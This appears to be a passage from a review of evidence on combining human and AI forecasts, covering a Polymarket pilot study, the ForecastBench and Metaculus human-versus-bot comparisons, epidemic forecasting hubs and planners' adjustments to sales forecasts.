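Ming concludes that collaborative traits, which the title calls "human capital", determine who does well with AI. The evidence for this is weak. The study tested many traits, so one result with the reported *p*-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The nine Cyborgs also scored well above other people who used a model on both reasoning tests, which casts doubt on the idea that reasoning ability is unimportant.

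### How far to trust the Polymarket study

Ming calls the study a pilot and the comparisons between styles descriptive, not causal. Several features of the data justify even more caution.

The styles were assigned after the fact, and Ming does not report whether whoever assigned them knew how accurate each person had been. The numbers of Cyborgs, Validators and Automators are all multiples of three, as they would be if whole teams shared a style. In that case the nine Cyborgs would be only three teams, whose members had discussed the same ten questions, and the effective sample would be much smaller than the number of people.

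The scores also vary surprisingly little. The 95% interval for the 35 people without a model runs from 0.144 to 0.150, which implies a standard deviation between individuals of only about 0.009. Luck alone should produce much more variation when each person answers ten questions. For example, someone who correctly gives an 80% chance to each of ten unrelated events will score 0.16 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.076. Ming notes that the variation was low and that this inflates some of the effect sizes, but does not explain why it was so low. Ming also excluded one participant for a score of −0.005. A Brier score cannot be negative, so there was a mistake in the data or the scoring.

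The comparison with the market is uncertain too. Ming writes that the Cyborgs "matched or exceeded" the market, although their average was slightly worse. The study did not fix when people made their forecasts relative to when it recorded the market price, which Ming plans to correct in a larger replication. Ming also does not report whether participants could see the price, but notes on the Cyborgs' discussions mention "what the market might be missing", which suggests that some of them had seen it. If so, scoring close to the market would not be evidence of skill, as was also the case for the AI system in the Financial Times test.

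### Managers, investors and superforecasters

Trials with professionals are rare. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, the live tournament on new ventures, compared language models with 346 managers and three investors with MBAs at predicting how much money 30 technology projects would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the amounts raised, against 0.45 for the best investor's ranking and 0.19 for the managers' pooled ranking. The managers were much better at finding the few big successes than at ranking all the projects. Their top five choices raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, within the leading models' range of 83% to 89%, while the best investor's top five raised 50%.

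Nobody in the tournament worked with a language model, but the paper cites two experiments in which people did. In one, using a model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic choice but did not necessarily improve their predictions, particularly under time pressure. In the other, the tool's design affected whether people examined its advice critically or let it make the decision.

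Chakravorti and colleagues let people trade alongside software agents in prediction markets on whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The agents, which were not language models, had learned from the outcomes of 402 earlier replication studies and traded according to 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published. The human traders came from the relevant field, could read the whole paper and had $25 to invest in each market. The replication results were not yet public.

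The markets that mixed people and software agents matched or beat agent-only markets in most fields, but not in marketing or education. This is one of the few live experiments in which adding people to a machine seems to have helped. However, each field had only five findings, so one surprising replication could change which market looked better. The mixed markets also fell short where people's knowledge should have been especially useful, since the agents had seen only five earlier replications in education and 20 in marketing and organisational behaviour.

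Evidence from financial analysts is less encouraging. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examines analysts' earnings forecasts before and after the data company FactSet added generative AI to its platform. Forecasts in reports that used FactSet became less accurate, while those of a machine-learning model with essentially the same information did not. The study suggests that analysts' limited attention caused the decline. The study was not randomized, so other changes could have contributed, although the researchers tested several alternative explanations.

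There appears to be no published trial of superforecasters working with a current language model. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment argues that the best approach is to combine superforecasters with AI, and objects that ForecastBench compares today's AI systems with superforecasters' forecasts from a single round in 2024, on different questions. The objection is a reasonable criticism of the claim that AI has caught up, but it isn't evidence that superforecasters would do better with a model, or that the two together would beat the model alone.

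### Comparison with experiments on other tasks

The pattern in the forecasting experiments is common elsewhere. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two brought a gain when people outperformed the AI and a loss when the AI outperformed people.

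In Ming's study the models were much better than the people, and most people with a model did worse than the models alone. This is to be expected, because someone who knows more than an adviser can usually recognise bad advice and ignore it, but someone who knows less can't judge the advice and is likely to make the answer worse by overruling it.

In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, the average loss relative to the better party was larger, at 0.35 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical combined result falls at about the 36th percentile of that party's results. People also gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when the AI was the stronger of the two. This was most common in decision tasks, which are closer to forecasting than creative tasks are. Crowdworkers, the participants in most forecasting experiments, gained less than others.

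These averages are somewhat uncertain. Results differed greatly between experiments, and few of the comparisons in the update included the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Ming's study is separate evidence, because it is a preprint and the update covers only peer-reviewed papers.

Ming's objection to averaging also applies to these reviews, since people who use AI well could still gain when the average result is a loss. The update found that when people and AI handled different parts of a task, the combination improved more on people working alone and also did better relative to the stronger of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

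Ming's notes describe a similar division of labor among the Cyborgs. The people looked for events that might make the forecast wrong, while the model kept the discussion close to the data. The planned replication would try to assign people to a style instead of observing which one they adopt. If those assigned to work as Cyborgs then beat the model alone, the advantage would come from the method rather than from the kind of person who chooses it.

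## Live tournaments and benchmarks of AI forecasters

How much a person can add to a language model's forecasts depends on how well the model forecasts alone, which changes with each new release. Two organisations keep measuring this on questions whose answers are not yet known. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Metaculus runs tournaments between automated forecasters, called bots, and "Pros", experienced forecasters whom it pays to serve as its human benchmark. Neither organisation set out to test hybrids, but few of the contestants are purely human or purely machine, because many of the AI systems have access to a market price before they answer and top human forecasters use AI for research.

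### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench runs a live test every two weeks by releasing a new set of questions that don't have answers yet. Developers of AI systems get 24 hours to submit forecasts, which is too little time for people to work through the whole set by hand.

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which software writes from templates using public records of conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One might ask whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Forecasters give a probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and INFER (now the RAND Forecasting Initiative) and need only one probability each. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two halves.

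The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because many concern one-off events that call for judgment. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out how often similar changes have happened, which language models do well. Good Judgment objects that the two types are not so distinct, because one of the institute's examples of a market question is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which anyone with climate records could treat as a dataset question.

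Each market question comes with a "freeze value", the market price or crowd forecast on the day the organisers built the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. A model that adjusts this price is a hybrid in the broad sense, because its final probability depends partly on the traders' judgment. Developers may also give their systems search tools, so a system could look up the current price instead.

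### The 2024 comparison

In July 2024 the organisers put 200 questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, each of whom answered at least 20. They compared the median human forecasts with forecasts from 17 language models, each run under several sets of instructions. The table shows some of the Brier scores that *ForecastBench* reports, on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better.

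| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, shown the price | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown the price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Claude's error on market questions was a fifth lower when it could see the market price, but the public still did better. Giving the models recent news articles did not help. When the researchers added questions that combined two events, the gap between the best model and the superforecasters roughly doubled, from 0.026 to 0.054. The researchers had not asked people about these combinations, so they calculated the human answers by assuming that the two events were independent.

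The best AI entries of 2024 already combined a model with a human crowd's forecasts, and they still lost clearly to the superforecasters. By scoring open market questions against the crowd's current estimate, the benchmark may even have inflated the scores of models that stayed close to that estimate.

### Parity in July 2026

The gap between AI models and human forecasters narrowed steadily. In a review of its own and others' research, Metaculus (2026) notes that the median member of the public initially ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. At that point the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better.

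In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This came about four months earlier than a straight-line projection had suggested. Cassi's system came closest to the superforecasters. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, then collects forecasts from several models. Another language model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. The figure for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems was 14% to 16%.

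On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which includes systems about ten days after they enter. The main leaderboard includes them after 50 days.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", since it means only that the test could not detect a difference. A test with few resolved questions will detect only large differences. The institute similarly warns that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

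### How much of the skill is the market's

One of Good Judgment's objections is that AI systems may copy market prices. An earlier analysis by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the market prices it had seen. If a system copies the market, a good score is little evidence of its own skill, as with the AI system in the Financial Times test.

A high correlation with market prices doesn't prove copying. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and on those any sensible forecaster will be close to the market. A better test is whether a system improves on the price. Dominus ran that test in August 2026 on 423,396 forecasts of resolved market questions.

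The benchmark publishes a score called the Brier Index. Unlike with a Brier score, higher is better. To adjust for question difficulty, the organisers first subtract the market price's squared error from the forecaster's on each question. They then add back the market's average error, take the square root, subtract the result from 1 and multiply by 100.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions (higher is better) |
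|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due, submitted unchanged | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the test models did little better than someone who knew nothing. Even when given the price, they were less accurate than the price alone. However, these are simple models working from fixed instructions, and the strongest entries use more elaborate procedures.

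Of the 527 sets of forecasts with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly unfair to entrants who had only the older price, because prices become more accurate as news arrives. On questions where both prices are available, the Brier score (0 to 1 scale) fell from 0.0843 for the older price to 0.0767 for the price on the due date, ten days later. A system with a search tool could therefore have improved on the older price's score by 9% just by looking up the current price.

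Two forecasters came close to a convincing lead over the market. Cassi's system led by 0.0220 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the superforecasters led by 0.0173. Dominus tests these two without the correction for multiple tests, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for ranking so high, largely on the same results. Cassi's lead is also nearly nine times the gain that Tiwari and colleagues measured when they pooled models with existing forecasts in a backtest. The questions and methods differ, but some of Cassi's lead is probably luck.

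The superforecasters had seen the market price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So on market questions, ForecastBench compares people who adjust a market price with machines that can do the same.

One of the 30 highest-ranked entries gave a forecast within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. Dominus warns that a forecast close to the market price does not prove copying. A system might arrive at a similar number independently, and outside developers do not publish the instructions they give their systems.

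### The dispute over the human baseline

The institute acknowledges that the age of its human baseline is a limitation, which is also Good Judgment's main complaint. It uses statistical extrapolation to compare today's systems with the superforecasters of July 2024, and this method becomes less reliable as time passes. The humans and machines have no market questions in common, so on this half of the benchmark the institute can only compare each group's lead over the market.

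Scoring forecasters relative to the market works if beating the market is equally hard on all questions. Dominus found that it isn't, because the average forecaster does best relative to the market where the price is least certain. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, because their questions happened to have a similar enough mix. The small number of questions matters more, since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved.

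The fixed baseline has also caused confusion about the published numbers. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although no forecasts had changed. It fell because the index includes the market price's average error over all questions so far, which had risen by 37%. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are from the same day. Cassi's August score of 76.6 beat the superforecasters' August score but was lower than their April score.

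Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas they normally rely on discussion and revision. The objection about working alone is overstated. *ForecastBench* describes a nine-day exercise in which, from about halfway through, participants could read each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question. The groups were small, averaging eight forecasts per question and sometimes only three. The objection about updating is fairer, but the AI systems also forecast each question only once. Allowing updates might favour people, who can follow a story for months, or machines, which can reread the news every hour.

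The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 and appears to have published no results by early December. Good Judgment expects that repeating the 2024 format would only "reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates and questions proposed by public and private decision-makers.

### Metaculus's Pros against its bots

Metaculus keeps its human baseline current by asking Pros to forecast new questions in each tournament. It also hides their forecasts from the bots, which keeps the bots from copying them directly. The tournaments are part of a programme that Metaculus now calls FutureEval. The programme also includes a leaderboard of AI models that all work from the same instructions (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026).

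Metaculus describes how the spring 2026 contest worked:

1. Metaculus released 327 questions, one every two hours, and later scored 297 of them. Typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date.
2. It chose about a third of the questions, mostly at random, for ten Pros. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts.
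3. The bots answered in the last hour and a half before a question closed. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.
4. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros had not answered, and the ten best became the bot team.
5. For yes-or-no questions, it took the median forecast of each team and compared the two.

Metaculus chooses the bots on separate questions, which is a good safeguard against picking bots that were merely lucky on the questions used to compare them with people. ForecastBench's leaderboard has no such step and ranks hundreds of entries on the same questions it uses for that comparison.

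The head-to-head score isn't a Brier score. If *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and *p* is the probability that the Pros gave, the score is

100 × ln(*b*/*p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bots say 60% and the Pros 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.70), or about −15. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.30), or about +29. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

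| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval follows from the reported *p*-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 57% instead of 70%. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3% lower.

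For the first year, the bots showed no sign of catching up with the Pros, although the models behind them were improving. Metaculus's explanations are that the contest added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, which bots handled badly, and that the Pros had learned to work as a team. A Metaculus bot that ran on GPT-4o throughout fell from 4th place to 82nd over the year, which suggests that the rest of the field was improving.

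The Pros' lead over bots had almost disappeared by spring 2026, according to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published on 2 September. In July, Good Judgment was still citing Metaculus's earlier finding that Pros led in every comparison "by a large margin". Metaculus published no comparison with Pros for the second half of 2025, so the scores do not show how quickly the gap narrowed.

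The two 2026 results are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's results, because people and machines got the same questions in the same week. But there were only 99 shared questions in spring, and the summer result is compatible with a real lead of six points for either the Pros or the bots. The bots also had small advantages: they could use news published after a Pro had last looked at a question, and the website rejects numeric forecasts far outside the allowed range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst mistakes. As Good Judgment points out, all the questions are short-term, so the contest provides no evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

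In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and led on numeric ones (3.47). Metaculus cautions against relying on this split by question type because the samples are small. In 2025, the bots had trailed badly on all three question types.

### Pooling among bots

Metaculus also tested bot teams of different sizes. In spring 2026 the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50. In summer the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, about what the best ten had scored two years earlier.

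For human forecasters, by contrast, *ForecastBench* cites a 2023 Metaculus analysis in which pooling everyone's forecasts consistently beat pooling only the best 5, 10 or 30 forecasters. This doesn't work for bots because they share too many mistakes. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents all said their final forecasts used a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

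This fits the earlier formula for forecasters with shared errors. At the error correlation that Spiro found among three language models, most of the possible gain comes from the first two or three bots. Adding dozens of weaker bots brings little new information, and because the team's forecast is a median, it soon depends more on the weaker bots than on the strong ones. Many of the weaker entries in spring were Metaculus's own 65 test bots, which nearly all used the same instructions with different models, some of them old.

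A few strong bots that make different mistakes are more useful in a hybrid than a large collection. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the spring tournament, followed this approach by adding xAI's Grok to its set of models because Grok's errors overlapped less with the others'. Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong, complementary bots next, but it has not yet shown that such a team beats one made up of the top scorers.

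Pooling also protects against missed forecasts, because a team still has its other members' forecasts when one bot fails to submit. On a spring leaderboard that ranked Pros and bots individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, partly because bots sometimes fail to submit. The bot Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the Pros, but it finished 15th because the ranking adds up points and it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. By summer, only four Pros beat every individual bot.

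### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots compete in the same ranking in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament that runs several times a year. The best of Metaculus's simple in-house bots placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 the next season and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. These rankings overstate how well the bots did, because most people who enter answer only a few questions. Among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the spring 2026 questions, the top in-house bot was still 33rd, in the lower half.

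More elaborate bots have done much better. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has an interest in the result. However, he compares the Cup to an exhibition match and does not treat it as proof that bots equal people.

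Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the number of questions at about fifty and, allowing for luck, calls humans and AIs a "statistical dead heat". With hundreds of entrants and so few questions, the winner will usually be both skilled and lucky. A developer who enters several bots is more likely to have a lucky one. The current Cup, which Metaculus (2026) lists as running until 1 January 2027, will add another season of results but not many more questions.

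### Pooling Pros with bots

Metaculus has forecasts from Pros and bots on the same questions, made at about the same time and without either group seeing the other's. These are close to ideal for testing a pool of the two, but there appears to be no published score for a team that mixes them, in FutureEval or any other live tournament. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies for readers to compare, but doesn't appear to combine them.

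The earlier algebra suggests what a mixed team might gain. If two sources are equally accurate, the best pool weights them equally, and its Brier score is lower than either source's by a quarter of *A*, the mean squared gap between their forecasts. If the Pros and the bots typically differ by ten percentage points, *A* is 0.01 and the gain is 0.0025 on the 0 to 1 scale, almost the same as in Tiwari and colleagues' backtest. If they typically differ by 20 points, the gain is 0.01. Metaculus could measure the gap before any question resolves.

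A plain average would beat the Pros alone even if the bots were slightly less accurate, as long as the bots' Brier score was worse by less than half of *A*, which is 0.005 when the typical gap between the two forecasts is ten points. It also needs no weights from past questions, so nobody could tune it with hindsight. The spring results give another reason to expect a gain. The Pros were usually slightly better than the bots but sometimes much worse, so moving their forecasts part of the way towards the bots' might worsen their scores a little on most questions and improve them a lot on a few.

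### What people add to a machine that matches them

IARPA and the early language-model experiments used people as the baseline and tested what a machine could add. Once a machine is as accurate as the best people and far cheaper, the question is how much human input still helps. De Neufville likewise asks how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

Bots still make mistakes that a person could catch. De Neufville reports that they can't always read web pages that people can, sometimes apply probability wrongly, and can be too confident in their reasoning. Metaculus's review describes bots that treated an open question as settled and gave a near-certain answer. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a confusion over units. Checking for errors like these takes less skill and time than forecasting every question from scratch, though developers may also fix them in software.

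People could also add knowledge that neither the bot nor the market has. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the two groups' forecasts for 16 US Senate elections on the day before the vote. The superforecasters' Brier score was 15% lower than the market's, or 17% lower if the Republican won in Alaska, which was still undecided. Iowa was the only race where the two favoured different candidates. The superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance, the market gave him 43%, and he won. Good Judgment did the scoring itself, and the comparison included no bot. The races were also not independent tests. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters were more confident than the market in the Democrat, and all four Democrats won, so one correct view of the national mood could explain much of the lead.

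The largest measured human contribution to these AI forecasts is the market price, which comes from traders' own judgments. Seeing it raised the scores of ForecastBench's test models from 51.5 to 68.1. Cassi AI's system may depend on prices far less than the test models do, but nobody outside the company can tell, because ForecastBench has no published score for the system without them. Its parity on market questions therefore doesn't show how well it would do if people stopped trading.

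## Hybrid forecasts in routine use in public health, business and finance

Health agencies and companies that rely on forecasts every week need them on time, even when the data are late or wrong. Their records show how people and models perform under those conditions. But almost none of these records come from randomized experiments, so they are weaker evidence of what caused a gain than IARPA's trial is.

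### Human entries in epidemic forecasting

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. Each week, research teams submit forecasts in a fixed format to a shared hub, which combines them into an ensemble forecast. About 30 academic and industry partners took part in 2024–25, according to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026), and CDC pooled their forecasts without fitting weights to past results. CDC uses the ensemble in its messages about flu, according to its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

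Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017), in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, describe an early contest entry based on human forecasts. Volunteers saw the flu curve so far and drew the rest of the season by hand on a website, and software took the median of their curves. The entry was one of two winners in 2014–15, with 48 volunteers, and one of three in 2015–16, with 23. It forecast the next one to four weeks at least as well as the statistical systems in the paper's comparison, but those systems almost always did better on the timing and height of the season's peak. Twelve experts also used the method to forecast the spread of chikungunya, a virus then new to much of the Americas, and their entry was not among the six winners.

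Hubs now ask for ranges of values and score them with the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a state will have between 100 and 160 hospital admissions. The score for that range is its width, 60, plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. An outcome of 150 gives a score of 60, and an outcome of 170 gives a score of 160. The WIS is a weighted average of the scores for many such ranges and the error of the median forecast. Researchers usually divide it by the baseline's score, so a relative WIS of 0.90 is 10% better than the baseline.

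### COVID-19 in Germany and Poland

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues submitted forecasts to a hub for 21 weeks, from October 2020 to March 2021 (*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, 2022). Some came from people, who set the middle and width of each forecast in a web application, and others came from epidemic models that ran with as little human intervention as possible. The baseline was the median of the other teams' models, of which there were about five on average. Only 32 people took part, and a typical crowd forecast combined six people's predictions. Only two people, both members of the research team, forecast every week.

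Two weeks ahead, the crowd's relative WIS was 0.89 for cases and 1.26 for deaths. A model can calculate the delay between reported cases and deaths, but people seem to find it hard to judge by eye. Case numbers can change direction when a government changes its rules. Germany announced a partial lockdown on 2 November 2020 and tightened its testing criteria nine days later. None of the forecasts predicted the peak in cases that month, but people adapted to the new trend fastest and the ensemble slowest. People were also far too confident. Their 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead.

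Because the hub keeps every forecast, Bosse and colleagues could recompute the ensemble with and without their own entries. Adding the crowd's forecasts and one of their models improved the ensemble's case forecasts at every horizon, by 10% at two weeks. For deaths, the same two entries helped only at one week, and made the ensemble 1% worse at two weeks and 5% worse at four. The enlarged ensemble's case forecasts were no better than the crowd's alone at one to two weeks, and were worse at longer horizons.

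Another of their models forecast deaths from earlier reported cases. Alone, it was 22% worse than the ensemble two weeks ahead, yet adding it would have improved the ensemble's death forecasts at every horizon. It was left out of the official ensemble because of concerns that it was too similar to their other model. The benefit also depended on how the forecasts were combined, since adding the model mostly made a plain average slightly worse.

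Some ordinary failures also occurred in live use. A software bug spoiled one model's first forecast, and another model's forecast arrived too late for the official ensemble on 28 December 2020.

### Pooling people and models in the United States

McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, found a similar split between cases and deaths. Adding people's forecasts to those of computational models improved the forecasts of cases, but forecasts of deaths stayed about the same or got worse. The researchers collected forecasts of national totals from 68 people on Metaculus, 323 people on the public website Good Judgment Open and 46 computational models, in six monthly rounds from January to June 2021, then calculated what a pool of all three would have forecast.

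The test covered only six forecasts of cases and six of deaths, during months when the epidemic was mostly shrinking. McAndrew and colleagues present it as a way to generate hypotheses. On average, people had missed 71% of the forecasts by the hub's deadline, compared with 34% for the models. The size of the gain depended on which of five methods the researchers used to estimate the missing forecasts.

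Human forecasts seem to help most where it is hardest to decide how much weight to give them. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* found that, during the pandemic, weights fitted to past accuracy worked well for forecasting deaths, because each model's accuracy was stable. They worked less well for cases, where accuracy varied from week to week.

### Forecasting through a model

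*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the German and Polish study that ran for 13 weeks from May to August 2021. Prizes, a leaderboard and weekly reminders raised the number of participants to 90, with 17 in a typical week. Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly. They could also forecast the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects), which a model converted into cases and deaths.

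The table shows relative WIS for forecasts two weeks ahead, where a score below 1 means the forecasts were more accurate than the European hub's ensemble. The ordinary scale measures errors in numbers of people, so the weeks around the July peak in cases dominate the score. The log scale measures proportional errors, so forecasting twice the true number worsens the score by about the same amount in a quiet week as in a busy one.

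| Crowd forecast | Cases, ordinary scale | Cases, log scale | Deaths, ordinary scale | Deaths, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Through the reproduction number | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| All forecasts combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

The combined crowd and the ensemble are best judged about equal, because which one did better depends on the scale. The ensemble included the crowd's combined forecast among its nine or ten members, so it was not a purely machine baseline. People could also consult any model they liked, so some human forecasts were probably already hybrids.

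Forecasting through the reproduction number worked about as well as direct forecasting for cases but roughly doubled the error for deaths. The website showed people the cases their estimate of that number implied but not the deaths, so they could not catch the model's mistakes in forecasting deaths. They also could not change its assumption about what share of cases would die, though that share was probably changing quickly at the time.

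Another way to combine the two is to treat human forecasts as data. In *Chimeric Forecasting*, McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024) used 696 forecasts by 25 people on Metaculus, made during the 2023–24 flu season, of when hospital admissions would peak in ten populous US states and how high they would go. They fitted an epidemic model first to hospital data alone, then to the hospital data and the human forecasts together.

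The version that combined the model with human forecasts was more accurate than the model alone more than four weeks ahead, but less accurate one to four weeks ahead near the peak. The model could not estimate from hospital data alone how many people were still susceptible, so it tended to project explosive growth. Adding human forecasts of a limited peak lowered its projections, which made them more accurate at longer range but too low when admissions were surging. The model without human input is probably an easier baseline to beat than CDC's ensemble.

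### Where flu forecasting stands now

In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) scored entries from 21 teams in the first season and 16 in the second, all computational models or combinations of models. The FluSight ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second, and it did worst when hospital admissions were changing fast. In its worst week of the second season, its 95% ranges for the following week contained the outcome in only 29% of places. The German results suggest that people could help most during sudden changes.

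*A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention's FluSight*, a 2026 analysis of ten seasons, found that the ensemble was among the best forecasts every year and that no type of model was consistently best. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, significantly so in four seasons. Teams may have learned from experience, or weaker ones may have dropped out. If they did learn, human judgment already contributes to these forecasts through the people who build the models.

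People still forecast respiratory disease directly, but few of their forecasts have published scores. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update December 2025* (2025) projected that hospital admissions for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) among children under five would peak at 20.6 per 100,000 a week. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) compared 114 public health officials with models for Pennsylvania's 2024–25 flu season. The officials were better at predicting that the H3 type of flu would dominate, and they gave less probability to implausible scenarios.

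Aygün and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, reported that software written by their AI system had an average WIS of 26 on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, compared with 29 for CDC's ensemble of human-built models. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, attributed virtually all of this 11% lead to its use of revised data. Hospitals report late and revise their figures, so the hub's teams had worked from preliminary numbers, while the AI-written software had the final ones. The two were equally accurate where the latest figure later changed by 1% or less, but the AI-written software appeared 31% better where it changed by more than 25%.

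A revised version then competed live in the 2025–26 season, with the same deadlines and preliminary data as everyone else. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system wrote, tested and improved its own models for flu, COVID-19 and RSV. According to Bracher and Funk, it topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. They caution that relative performance can vary a lot over time, and this was a single season, but the live result is still much stronger evidence than the backtest.

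### Managers' adjustments to sales forecasts

Companies combine people and models on a much larger scale, by letting planners edit the sales forecasts that software produces. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin found that planners at four companies had adjusted 75% of the forecasts. Petropoulos (2016) cites 91% for one organisation.

Fildes and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Planners' adjustments improved average accuracy in three of them. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because they reflected something specific, such as a promotion or a lost customer. Small ones often did harm, and may have been reactions to noise in the sales figures. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the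 wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, though this varied between datasets. Upward changes were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes usually helped, particularly large ones. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues, which undercuts the usual argument for letting them adjust forecasts.

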